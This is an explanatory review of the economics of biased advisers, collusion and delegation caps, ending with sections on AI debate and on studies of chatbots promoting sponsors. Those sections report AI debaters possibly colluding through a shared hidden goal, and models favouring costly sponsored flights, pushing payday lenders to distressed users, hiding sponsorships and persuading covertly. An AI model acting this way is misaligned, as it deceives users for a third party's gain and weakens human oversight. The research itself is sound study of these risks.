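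The rule also fails if the advisers agree beforehand to say 60. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for a broader class of decisions. According to the paper, a decision maker can benefit from consulting several people privately because they can't coordinate their stories, but no private procedure is both efficient and safe from collusion.

Advisers who speak in turn can coordinate without meeting secretly, because the second has already heard the first. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, found that if both are biased in the same direction, consulting them in turn is no better than consulting only the less biased one. If both want a higher figure, for example, the second has little reason to correct the first's exaggeration. Advisers with opposed biases can be more useful.

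Glynia (2022), in *Essays on Information Economics*, describes how the client can use the advisers' opposing biases. Suppose the first adviser wants the client to invest 10 points more than is best, and the second wants 10 points less. When the second disagrees with the first, the client asks whether, if the first had told the truth, the second would gain from having the client follow the second's advice instead. If so, the client ignores the objection as self-serving.

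If the right share is 50 percent and the first adviser says so, the second would prefer any figure between 30 and 50, so the client ignores objections in that range. If the first adviser says 60 instead, the client ignores only objections between 40 and 60. The second can then say 40, just outside that range, and the client will accept it. The first adviser ends up with 40 instead of the 50 they would have got by being honest.

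This doesn't work near the ends of the scale. If the right share is 5 percent and the first adviser says 15, the second would have to answer "minus 5" to be believed, which is not a possible share. Krishna and Morgan find that when experts speak in turn, there is no equilibrium in which they reveal everything they know.

Glynia points out that the client must know the direction and size of both advisers' biases. Suppose the client thinks the second adviser wants 10 points less, when that adviser really wants 20 less. If the first adviser honestly says "50", the second can say "30", which is exactly what the second wants, and the client will accept it as a correction.

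### Asking each expert a different question

Decisions often have several parts, and an expert who is biased about one part may be trustworthy about another. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that for such decisions two experts can reveal everything they know, however large their biases.

Suppose a town should spend 40 million dollars on roads and 60 million on schools. One adviser wants 10 million more spent on each, and so agrees with the town about the gap between the two budgets. A second wants to move 10 million from schools to roads, and so agrees about the total. The town asks the first adviser only about the gap and the second only about the total. It can work out both budgets from a gap of 20 million and a total of 100 million. Neither adviser gains by lying if the other is honest.

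The town has to know the direction of the biases to choose the right questions, but their size doesn't matter here. If the first adviser secretly wanted 10 million more for roads and nothing extra for schools, they would report a gap of 10 million. The town would then spend 45 million on roads and 55 million on schools. Meyer and colleagues note that Battaglini's method also fails when budgets or other limits restrict what the decision maker can do.

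Errors in the experts' information cause a further problem. If the second adviser knows the total exactly, the first cannot change it by what they say about the gap. But if the second has only an estimate, the town may also use the gap to estimate the total, for example because towns with a large gap usually need to spend more overall. The first adviser can then raise the total by misreporting the gap. Levy and Razin (2007) show in *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that this kind of link between questions limits how much experts can convey.

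Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested Battaglini's idea with students in Taiwan. The advisers saw which of four boxes was correct (left or right, up or down), and the decision maker chose a box after hearing their recommendations. Everyone could see everyone's payoffs. The table shows how often decision makers chose the best box for themselves in the last 30 of 50 rounds. Guessing would have been correct 25 percent of the time.

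| Version of the game | One adviser | Two advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser's favourite box sometimes differs in both directions | 39% | 48% |
| Adviser's favourite box always agrees in one direction | 45% | 73% |

In the harder version, the success rate with two advisers rose from 48 to 84 percent when one could speak only about left and right and the other only about up and down. A decision maker who knows where each expert's interests lie may therefore do well to stop them from commenting on anything else.

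### Disagreement shows that somebody lied

If two experts have seen the same evidence and report different things, the decision maker knows that at least one of them is lying, but not which one. Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021), in *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*, show that this knowledge can be enough to keep both experts honest.

In one example, a decision maker starts with a 45 percent chance that some claim is true. Two experts with the same interests run the same test, which either lowers the chance to 30 percent or raises it to 60. A single expert would want to misreport either result. With two experts, the decision maker responds to conflicting reports by acting as if the chance were 40 percent. Whichever result the test gives, the experts prefer the action that follows truthful reports to that one, so neither lies.

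However, the experts choose the test that suits them best. In this example, they would stop reporting honestly if the test settled the question completely. The experts must also have the same evidence, because those who have studied different evidence can disagree honestly, and their disagreement doesn't prove that any of them is being dishonest.

Hidden motives make it harder for a decision maker to find a response that deters every liar. Suppose one adviser says 50 percent and the other says 60, and either might want a much higher or a much lower figure. Choosing a figure below 50 would reward a liar who wanted less, choosing one above 60 would reward a liar who wanted more, and choosing one in between would also reward a liar. Meyer and colleagues prove that when the decision maker doesn't know which direction each adviser favors, full honesty requires a response that punishes a liar whatever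 the liar wants.

Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, avoid the problem by giving each expert only part of the answer to report. Suppose the client divides the scale from 0 to 100 percent into nine equal bands. One adviser names a colour and the other a number, using this code:

| Band | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
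| First adviser | red | green | blue | red | green | blue | red | green | blue |
| Second adviser | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Each word means little alone, but the two together identify one band. An adviser who lies moves the client at least two bands, or 22 points, which is too far to benefit the adviser if their bias is only 5 points in either direction. The client's typical error is about 3 points. The client needs to know that the biases are small, but not which way either adviser leans.

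The code can fail if the advisers' information differs slightly. When the right share is about 33 percent, the first adviser may place it in band 4 and say "red" while the second places it in band 3 and says "3". The client would then invest 72 percent. Ambrus and Lu avoided this problem by adding an impartial mediator or a second round of talk. But Lu (2017), in *Coordination-free equilibria in cheap talk games*, found that if advice has to work under a broad range of beliefs about such errors, it conveys only part of what the experts know.

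### What second opinions achieve

People in experiments rarely use such elaborate strategies. Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, found that advisers revealed everything they knew in some settings but usually exaggerated and conveyed only part of it. Minozzi and Woon (2019), in *The limited value of a second opinion*, found that decision makers did no better with two advisers than with one, whether or not the advisers' interests were opposed. Decision makers with one adviser already learned more than theory predicts, because they corrected for the adviser's exaggeration.

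In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (2016), Minozzi and Woon also tested two advisers whose preferences were private. The advisers exaggerated more and more over time until communication broke down. This is the laboratory test closest to the situation of a client who hears two experts and knows neither one's motive.

Competition can also give experts a reason to lie. In *Project selection with biased advice*, Martínez-Carrasco, Schmidbauer and Hamman (2025) studied managers who each want the company to fund their own project. A manager with a poor project can admit it and hope to have a good one next time, but a rival may win the funding first. If half of all projects are poor, their model implies that two managers will be honest only if a good project is worth at least three times as much as a poor one. With three managers, it must be worth seven times as much. In the laboratory,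 people also told the truth less often when they had more competitors.

Second opinions look more promising for credence goods, because the second expert can make a fresh diagnosis. In the earlier dental example, dentists told 50 of 100 patients that they needed a filling, and 20 of the 50 didn't. If those 50 patients saw a second dentist who made unnecessary recommendations at the same rate but independently, about 36 would be told again that they needed a filling, and only 6 of them wouldn't need one. But if both dentists misread the same faint shadow on an X-ray, the second opinion wouldn't help. Mimra, Rasch and Waibel found in a laboratory market for credence goods that experts overtreated less when customers could pay for a second diagnosis (*Second Opinions in Markets for Expert Services*, 2016).

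A second expert may also discourage the first from doing research. Suppose a report costs 60 dollars to obtain and is worth 100 dollars to an adviser if the client sees it. A single adviser will get it. If two advisers would both benefit from either one getting it, and neither knows what the other will do, each gets it 40 percent of the time in equilibrium, and the client sees it only 64 percent of the time. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in Concealable Information by Biased Experts*, found that experts can cut back on research in this way even when their biases are opposed. A client may therefore be better off consulting only one expert.

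### AI models that argue with each other

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed using opposed interests to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two models argue for different answers, a weaker judge picks the winner, and training rewards the model that wins. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one. In their first test, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59 percent of the time when the pixels were random, and 89 percent when two debaters chose them.

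Later experiments used language models as the experts. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges about stories they couldn't read, while two models that had read them argued for different answers. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time with the debate and 60 percent without help. For weaker AI judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent. The debaters could support their claims with quotations that a program had checked against the story, so the judges had some verifiable evidence and didn't have to rely only on the debaters' word. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found that people judged disputed factual claims up to 10 percentage points more accurately after hearing two AI advisers argue opposite sides than after consulting one.

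A dishonest debater may still win by making an argument so long and tangled that an honest opponent can't find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) address this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, where one model breaks its claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They prove that an honest debater can win without needing much more computing power than its opponent, provided that small errors in those estimates don't change the overall answer.

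Debate gives the models a known reason to oppose each other, but it doesn't rule out a hidden reason to cooperate. If both acquired the same unintended goal in training, they might both leave a falsehood unchallenged when doing so serves that goal. Two copies of one model are especially likely to share such a goal and to have the same gaps in their knowledge.

For the same reason, agreement between copies of a model is weak evidence. If training has biased a model toward fund A, a hundred more copies will recommend it too, like advisers whose firm pays them all to sell it. Asking repeatedly can average out random mistakes, but not those that every copy makes. Models from different companies are only partly independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong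 answer 60 percent of the time.

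## When should the decision be handed to the expert?

An expert who expects the client to discount the advice has a reason to exaggerate, and letting the expert make the decision removes that reason. A client may therefore do better to let a biased expert decide than to ask for advice, provided the bias isn't too large.

Suppose a town needs flood defences. The right amount to spend, t, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 million dollars, and only the town's engineer knows it. The town's loss is the square of its error in millions of dollars, so spending 200,000 dollars too much or too little gives a loss of 0.04. The engineer likes large projects and wants to spend 100,000 dollars more than t, a bias b of 0.1. This is the same model as the client and the stocks, except that the engineer can spend more than 1 million dollars.

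### Four ways to use the engineer

A town that decides alone does best to spend half a million. Its average loss is then 1/12, or 0.083.

If the town asks for advice, the engineer again has only two credible messages, "low" when t is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise. The town's average loss is then (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031.

If the town lets the engineer decide, the engineer always spends 0.1 too much. The loss is 0.1², or 0.010.

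The town can do slightly better by forbidding the engineer to spend more than 0.9. The engineer then spends exactly 0.9 whenever t is above 0.8. The right amount in those cases averages 0.9, so no other single figure would give a smaller average loss across them. The errors are spread evenly between 0.1 too much and 0.1 too little, and their average square is 0.0033. The engineer still overspends by 0.1 in the other 80 percent of cases, so the overall average loss is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.0033, or about 0.0087.

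For any known bias b up to 1/2, the best cap is 1 − b, and the town's average loss is b² − 4b³/3. The table gives this loss for several biases.

| Bias b | Town decides alone | Advice | Full delegation | Delegation with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
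| 0.40 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a principal does better to delegate than to ask for advice as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In this example, full delegation beats deciding alone for biases below about 0.29, and advice conveys nothing once the bias reaches 0.25. Delegation is therefore better than advice whenever advice is of any use. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, explain that bias distorts communication by an order of magnitude more than it distorts an expert's own decisions. When the bias in the table falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the loss from delegation falls by a factor of 100 and the loss from advice by a factor of only about nine.

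The town has to keep its promise not to interfere. If an engineer spends 0.6, the town can infer that the right amount is 0.5 and will be tempted to cut the budget to that. Once engineers expect such cuts, the town is back to relying on advice. In *Relational delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2007) study principals with limited power to commit themselves and find that a simple cap is still the best arrangement when the bias is small. Dessein found that even keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

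Advice can still work better than delegation if the town controls what the engineer knows. Suppose the town pays only for a rough survey, which reveals which quarter of the range contains t. The engineer would now like to spend 0.1 more than the middle of that quarter. Naming the next quarter up would make the town spend 0.15 more than the engineer wants, while the truth makes it spend only 0.1 less. The engineer therefore tells the truth, and the town loses only 0.0052. *Informational control and organizational design* establishes this reversal of Dessein's result more generally. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* shows that, for some degrees of conflict, advice also works better than delegation when a minister hears a junior official's advice through a senior official with the opposite bias.

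### When the town doesn't know the bias

Now suppose the engineer is equally likely to be unbiased or to want to spend 0.4 too much, and the town can't tell which.

| Arrangement | Loss with an unbiased engineer | Loss with a biased engineer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town decides alone | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Advice ("low" or "high") | 0.033 | 0.089 | 0.061 |
| Full delegation | 0 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
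| One cap, at 0.72 | 0.008 | 0.080 | 0.044 |
| Town learns the bias and sets the cap to match | 0 | 0.075 | 0.037 |

Full delegation is now worse than asking for advice and almost as bad as ignoring the engineer. The biased engineer always says "high", so the town can believe a report of "low", which an unbiased engineer gives when t is below 0.38. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof note that either advice or full delegation can be better when the manager is unsure how severe the conflict is.

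The cap does much better than either. At 0.72, it stops the unbiased engineer in the 28 percent of cases where more than that is needed, and the biased one in 68 percent of cases. As long as the cap is above every possible bias, the best single cap is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias. Squaring gives large biases extra weight, so a few very biased engineers lower the best cap a good deal. If just one engineer in ten had the bias of 0.4, the best cap would still be only 0.87.

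Delegating with a single cap, without knowing the engineer's motive, reduces the loss from 0.083 to 0.044. Learning the motive as well would reduce it to 0.037, a further reduction about one-sixth as large. Knowing the motive helps so little here because, as with the two funds, it doesn't reveal the right choice.

A town choosing between engineers has more reason to care about uncertainty over their bias. Its loss is 0.0087 with an engineer known to have a bias of 0.1. If the engineer is equally likely to have no bias or a bias of 0.2, the average bias is the same, but the loss is 0.015 even with the best cap.

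### Why a simple cap is hard to improve on

Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, credit Bengt Holmström with introducing the delegation problem in 1977. He proved that in a setting like the town's, where the expert's bias is known, the best rule lets the expert choose any option within an interval. Economists have since used the theory to study tariff caps, fiscal rules and the regulation of monopolies.

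A more complicated rule might forbid some amounts in the middle. Suppose the engineer has a known bias of 0.1 and can't spend between 0.4 and 0.6. When t is between 0.3 and 0.5, the engineer spends either 0.4 or 0.6 instead. The overspend still averages 0.1, but it now varies from 0 to 0.2, which raises the average squared error from 0.010 to 0.013. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, shows that gaps add this kind of risk whatever the engineer's bias.

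Gaps in the range of allowed choices can help if the expert reacts too little to the facts. Suppose a timid engineer wants to spend half a million plus a tenth of the difference between the true need, t, and half a million. Left alone, this engineer would always spend between 0.45 and 0.55 million, and the town would lose 0.068. If the town allows only 0.25 or 0.75 million, the engineer picks whichever is closer to the true need, and the loss falls to 0.021. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, give conditions under which an interval without gaps is best, and show that these conditions hold when the two parties' preferences are similar enough. Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo (2025), in *Generalized Delegation*, extend the theory to rules with gaps, and mention hospitals that make volunteers choose from fixed shifts.

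The town might also try to get the engineer to reveal the bias by offering a choice of rules. It would like to let an unbiased engineer decide freely and hold a biased one to a cap of 0.6, but the biased engineer would claim to be unbiased. Tanner proves that when large errors are at least as harmful as they are here, no such menu beats a single cap. This holds for any number of possible biases, however likely each one is, provided the town can't use payments.

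Menus can work when the loss rises only in proportion to the error. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. The best single cap is then 0.75. Following Tanner's method, the town could instead offer two rules:

- anything up to 0.75, except amounts between 0.4 and 0.6
- anything from 0.4 to 0.74

The more biased engineer picks the second rule, because they never want to spend less than 0.4 and often want an amount that the first rule forbids. The less biased engineer picks the first rule, accepting its gap to keep the low amounts. So the engineer who picks the rule with the more extreme options is more trustworthy. But offering this choice reduces the town's loss by less than 1 percent, so a single cap would do nearly as well.

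### What managers do in the laboratory

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested delegation with three projects, A, B and C. Only the worker knew which of four situations had arisen. In three, the manager and worker wanted the same project. In the fourth, A paid the manager 120 and the worker 10, C paid the reverse, and B paid each 80. The manager could ask the worker for a message and then decide, or delegate the choice and forbid some projects.

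If the conflict arises 40 percent of the time, a manager who delegates should forbid C. The worker then settles for B when the conflict arises, and the manager earns 70 on average. The manager would earn 60 by allowing all three projects and 64 by allowing only A.

Managers who delegated set tighter limits when conflict was more likely, but the likelihood of conflict had no clear effect on whether managers delegated. They often kept the decision for themselves. Keeping it did less harm than it might have, because workers almost always told the truth when interests were aligned and distorted their messages mainly when interests conflicted. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof also describe an earlier experiment by Lai and Lim, in which many managers refused to delegate even where in theory they should have.

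### Limits on many decisions at once

A client who delegates many similar decisions can set limits on them as a group, and may then not need to know the expert's bias. In *Aligned Delegation*, Frankel (2014) looks for rules under which every type of expert acts as if they shared the client's preferences.

Suppose the engineer is responsible for two sites, which need 0.2 million and 0.6 million, and must spend exactly 1 million in total. An unbiased engineer has 0.2 million more than the sites need and, since large errors are disproportionately bad, splits it equally, spending 0.3 and 0.7 million. An engineer with a bias of 0.4 million would like to spend 0.6 and 1.0 million, which is 0.6 million over the budget. This engineer therefore takes 0.3 million off each site and also spends 0.3 and 0.7 million. A bias that is the same for both sites affects only the total the engineer would like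 to spend, which the town has fixed.

The town's remaining loss comes from setting the budget before anyone knows the sites' needs. With N sites, this loss is 1/(12N) per site, as Frankel (2011) calculates in an earlier draft. The draft also covers a stricter rule, in which the engineer only ranks the sites by need and the town assigns a fixed sum to each rank.

| Number of sites | Loss per site, fixed total | Loss per site, ranking |
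|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| 50 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

With three sites, a fixed total already costs less per site than the 0.037 that the town would lose on a single site if it knew the engineer's motive. With one site, the rule gives the engineer no say. (The figures ignore occasional cases where an equal split would require negative spending on a site.)

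Frankel proves that if the constant bias could be of any size, no other rule gives the principal a better worst-case guarantee. Ranking protects against more kinds of bias. Fixing only the class average doesn't stop a teacher from giving everyone a B, but a strict grading curve does. The curve works as long as the teacher agrees that better students should get higher grades.

Neither rule helps if the expert favours one particular option. An engineer who takes a kickback from the contractor at one site will move money to that site from the others, or rank it first. Frankel's rules also work less well when the expert decides one case before seeing the next. With two sites, the loss per site under a fixed total rises from 0.042 to 0.063.

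Employers can use a similar limit when hiring. *Selecting Applicants* (Frankel, 2019) considers a firm that sees applicants' test scores but relies on a manager to interview them. If the firm is unsure of the manager's biases, it may do well to let the manager hire any group whose average score is high enough. The manager can then hire someone who tested badly but interviewed well, as long as the other hires score high enough to keep the average up.

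### Should the client choose the most like-minded expert?

If the expert already knows the answer, a smaller bias is always better for the client. But an expert who still has to investigate may do more work if they don't fully share the client's views.

Ball and Gao study an expert who can learn t only through costly effort. An unbiased engineer who skips the research would spend 0.5, so the town can encourage research by forbidding amounts close to 0.5. But if the research fails, this rule hurts the town, because 0.5 is also the town's best guess. An engineer with a bias of 0.04 who learns nothing would want to spend 0.54. If the town forbids everything between 0.50 and 0.58, that engineer will be willing to spend 0.50, which is what the town wants.

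The town may therefore prefer a slightly biased engineer. In Ball and Gao's main example, the ideal bias never exceeds about 0.045. When research costs are near the level where bias helps most, the benefit is roughly 0.0007 in the units used here, about as large as the harm that a bias of 0.027 does when the engineer is already informed.

*Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) gives a different reason to avoid a like-minded expert. Suppose a president is 80 percent sure that the first of two policies is right and must appoint a minister to choose between them. The minister can find out for certain, but the effort is equivalent to a loss of 0.3, on a scale where choosing the right policy is worth 1. A minister who shares the president's view would expect to gain only 0.2 by investigating, so they would just adopt the first policy. An undecided minister would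 expect to gain 0.5, so they would investigate. By the president's estimate, this raises the chance of choosing correctly from 80 to 100 percent.

When experts can also choose what to investigate and how thoroughly, their initial opinions affect both their effort and the decision. Ilinov and colleagues find that the best expert in this case leans the same way as the principal, but less strongly. This holds whether the expert makes the decision or only recommends one.

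Both results assume that the principal knows the expert's views. In Ilinov and colleagues' model, experts have public reputations for their opinions. A principal who picks an expert for their apparent independence may instead get one with a hidden stake in the other option, and the harm from that stake could easily outweigh the benefit of the extra research.

### Irreversible harm and missing options

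In these examples, the town's loss is the same whether it spends too much or too little on flood defences. But spending too little is more serious than wasting money, because a flood can kill people. The cap of 0.72 leaves the town underprotected when it most needs protection. If it needs to spend a million dollars, it will fall short by 280,000 dollars.

If underspending does ten times as much harm as overspending by the same amount, the best cap rises from 0.72 to 0.91. A biased engineer can then overspend almost freely. If a mistake would be catastrophic, the town may do better to let the engineer exceed the cap after an outside review than to look for the best fixed cap.

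Combining many decisions doesn't solve this problem. Frankel's draft shows that the principal's average result approaches the ideal as the number of decisions grows, but only if no single decision remains important relative to the total. An expert who does well on 99 small projects and causes a disaster on the hundredth could still satisfy a rule about the average.

These models also assume that the principal knows all the options and can decide which to allow. In practice the expert often draws up the list. An engineer who wants an expensive wall can present three wall designs, all under the cap, and never mention that restoring a marsh would cost less. The engineer could also split a large project into two that each fit under the cap. To prevent both, the town needs someone else to propose alternatives, and it needs a cap on the engineer's total spending.

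## Whose interests do AI advisers serve?

An engineer who draws up the list of options can mislead a town without breaking any of its rules, and an AI assistant that picks three hotels out of three hundred can do the same to a traveller. The developer that trained the model, the booking site that wrote its instructions, and the hotels that wrote the descriptions it reads may all have influenced its choice.

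For an AI model, a motive can simply mean a stable tendency to favour some outcome, such as the sale of one airline's tickets, whether or not the model has a mind. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, offer a way to measure commercial tendencies of this kind. They compare how often a model recommends a product to the same user in the same situation with and without some intervention:

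commercial influence = chance of recommending the product with the intervention − chance without it.

If telling a model about a sponsorship deal raises its chance of recommending an airline from 50 to 80 percent, the influence is 30 percentage points. But this measures only the effect of telling the model about the deal. If training had already biased the model toward that airline, it would recommend the airline too often in both cases, and the comparison wouldn't reveal the bias.

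### Training, instructions and conversation

Developers train a model by rewarding some answers over others, so if the people who rate the answers prefer reassuring ones, the model will tend to reassure. A company that deploys the model then adds a system prompt, which is instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally can't see. Text added to the conversation later, such as an advertisement or a web page that the model looks up, can also change the answer.

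In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) describes the people who rely on an AI system as principals and the system as their agent. Human agents have values of their own, but LaCroix argues that an AI agent has only the objectives that people program into it. Those objectives can still conflict with what people want, because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly.

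Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't state what to do in every circumstance, and LaCroix mentions incomplete contracting as one framework for designing AI. When a contract between people doesn't cover a situation, courts, custom and common sense help to fill the gap. A system prompt can have similar gaps. For example, it might name an airline as a sponsor without stating what to do when the sponsor's ticket costs twice as much as a rival's. The model's training then largely determines what the model does.

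LaCroix also asks whose objectives count. A booking assistant could do exactly what the site's owner wants and still serve the traveller badly.

One AI model can also be another's principal. Suppose a travel assistant asks a second model to search for flights, and that model reads about forty and reports three. The assistant then has the same problem with the second model that the traveller has with the assistant. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) trace such hidden information partly to the limited amount of text each model can take in. They also cite experiments in which models pursued goals that nobody had assigned, which would mean that some objectives don't come from a programmer's specification.

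Arguably, none of this involves a motive. A model that recommends a sponsor's flight because of its system prompt is following instructions, and a model that overrates a drug after reading an advertisement is making an error. The difference matters for fixing the problem, since a company can delete an instruction in a minute but may have to retrain a model to remove a tendency. But the user sees only the recommendation, and overpays by the same amount whatever the cause. Clients of human advisers are in the same position when they can't tell whether an adviser wants the commission, is obeying the firm or is mistaken.

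### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI launched advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, its ad revenue was running at $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service and that it was available in 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports 83 countries, and 20,000 advertisers in late August.

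Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model interprets the user's intent over several turns of a ChatGPT conversation and runs the auction for the ad space. OpenAI says the ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It repeated this in October when it announced ads with pictures, which it planned to label and keep separate from the images users ask ChatGPT to create (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026)).

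Qiu and Mei compiled the official positions of six services as of May 2026.

| Service | Official position |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads below the answer for eligible users of the free and Go plans |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, based on the whole conversation, with an explanation of the connection |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and, in some markets, within the overview |
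| Meta AI | No disclosed paid placement in chats, but Meta may use chats to personalise ads elsewhere |
| Perplexity | Product listings, which advertisers can't pay to appear in |
| Claude | No ads, and no influence from advertisers on answers |

In a test of 50,000 prompts by SE Ranking, a search-marketing company, ChatGPT showed ads for 25 to 30 percent of commercial queries, about as often as Google's AI Mode (Kitson (2026), in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*). Among American desktop users, ads appeared in 47 percent of ChatGPT chats about video games (Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*).

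These figures count visible ads, so they can't confirm or refute OpenAI's claim that ads don't affect ChatGPT's answers. To test this, someone would have to ask the same questions many times with the advertising system on and off. An outsider could compare free accounts with ad-free paid accounts, but the two might also use different models. According to *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, many ChatGPT users believe they have seen paid placements in answers, but an unpaid recommendation of a well-known brand would look the same.

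Qiu and Mei found no product whose public documentation disclosed an auction for content inside its answers, though academics have designed several. The usual tests of a model's quality might not reveal paid content. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), researchers instructed models to work ads into their responses, and performance fell by only about 2 percent on certain benchmarks.

### The sponsored flight

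*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 models handle a conflict between a user's interests and a sponsor's. Each model acted as the assistant on a flight-booking site, and its system prompt mentioned the site's sponsorship deals with certain airlines. The user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model could offer a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one on a comparable schedule for $500 to $700.

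Eighteen of the 23 models favoured the sponsored flight. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83 percent of the time. Two rewordings of the system prompt made no significant difference, so the results probably reflect fairly stable tendencies in the models. The models generally recommended the expensive sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off. Reasoning before answering widened this gap, lowering the rate by an average of 9 percentage points for poorer users and raising it by 17.5 points for richer ones.

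Wu and colleagues then varied the user's wealth and the site's commission, and fitted a formula much like the one for the fund adviser who weighed commissions against the client's benefit:

log(chance of sponsored flight / chance of other flight) = α − β × (extra price / user's wealth) + γ × (commission on sponsored flight).

Here β measures how much the model responds to the cost to the user, γ how much it responds to the company's gain, and α how strongly it favours the sponsor regardless of either. Almost all models had a moderate to high tendency to recommend the sponsor from the start. Most also responded to the cost to the user, but less consistently to the size of the commission. An adviser who was simply after money would care how much each sale paid, so many of these models seem to promote sponsors more out of habit. However, a model that already recommends the sponsor nearly every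 time can't respond much to a larger commission.

When users could afford only the cheaper ticket, models recommended the more expensive sponsored one 21 percent of the time on average. Their written reasoning often included the point that someone who can't afford a ticket is unlikely to buy it, so the low rate may not reflect concern for the user. When users could afford neither ticket, the rate was 31 percent.

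Telling a model to act only in the customer's interest didn't reliably solve the problem. Many models recommended the sponsor less often, but few stopped completely. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often in nearly every version of this test, often more than 90 percent of the time. Without extended reasoning, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended it much less often whichever side it was told to favour. A company that writes "put the customer first" in its system prompt therefore still has to test what the model does.

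In another experiment, the user had already chosen an unsponsored flight and asked to book it. GPT-5.1 with reasoning brought up the sponsored alternative about 94 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers in any model's replies, so a user who checked those details would have found no errors. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they left out its price 21 percent of the time on average and failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time.

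In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with ten models that anyone can download and two older ones from OpenAI. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 47 percent of the time on average, with individual rates from 17 to 81 percent. A first attempt to measure how often the assistants concealed the sponsorship gave a misleadingly low rate of 3 percent. The language model judging the replies had also seen the assistants' hidden reasoning, which contained the word "sponsoring", and wrongly concluded that they had told users about the sponsorship.

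The most worrying results came from another scenario, in which the system prompt told the models to promote payday lenders and the user described financial distress. The ten downloadable models mentioned these lenders or their loans in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. Maier and colleagues counted mentions with a keyword search, which also picks up warnings against a lender, but they estimate that this inflated similar counts by less than 2 percent.

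### Persuading people to choose sponsored books

The flight experiments measured what models recommend but not how people respond. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, while others talked to a chatbot based on one of five leading models.

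| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

(The last column gives the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, counting participants who noticed no bias as zero.)

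Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot tried to persuade participants. The five models were about equally persuasive. When the chatbot tried to persuade without being told to hide its intent, only 22 percent of participants noticed any bias, but those who did could usually tell which books it had promoted. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent made the persuasion harder to detect but also reduced the chatbot's advantage over the search page by about half.

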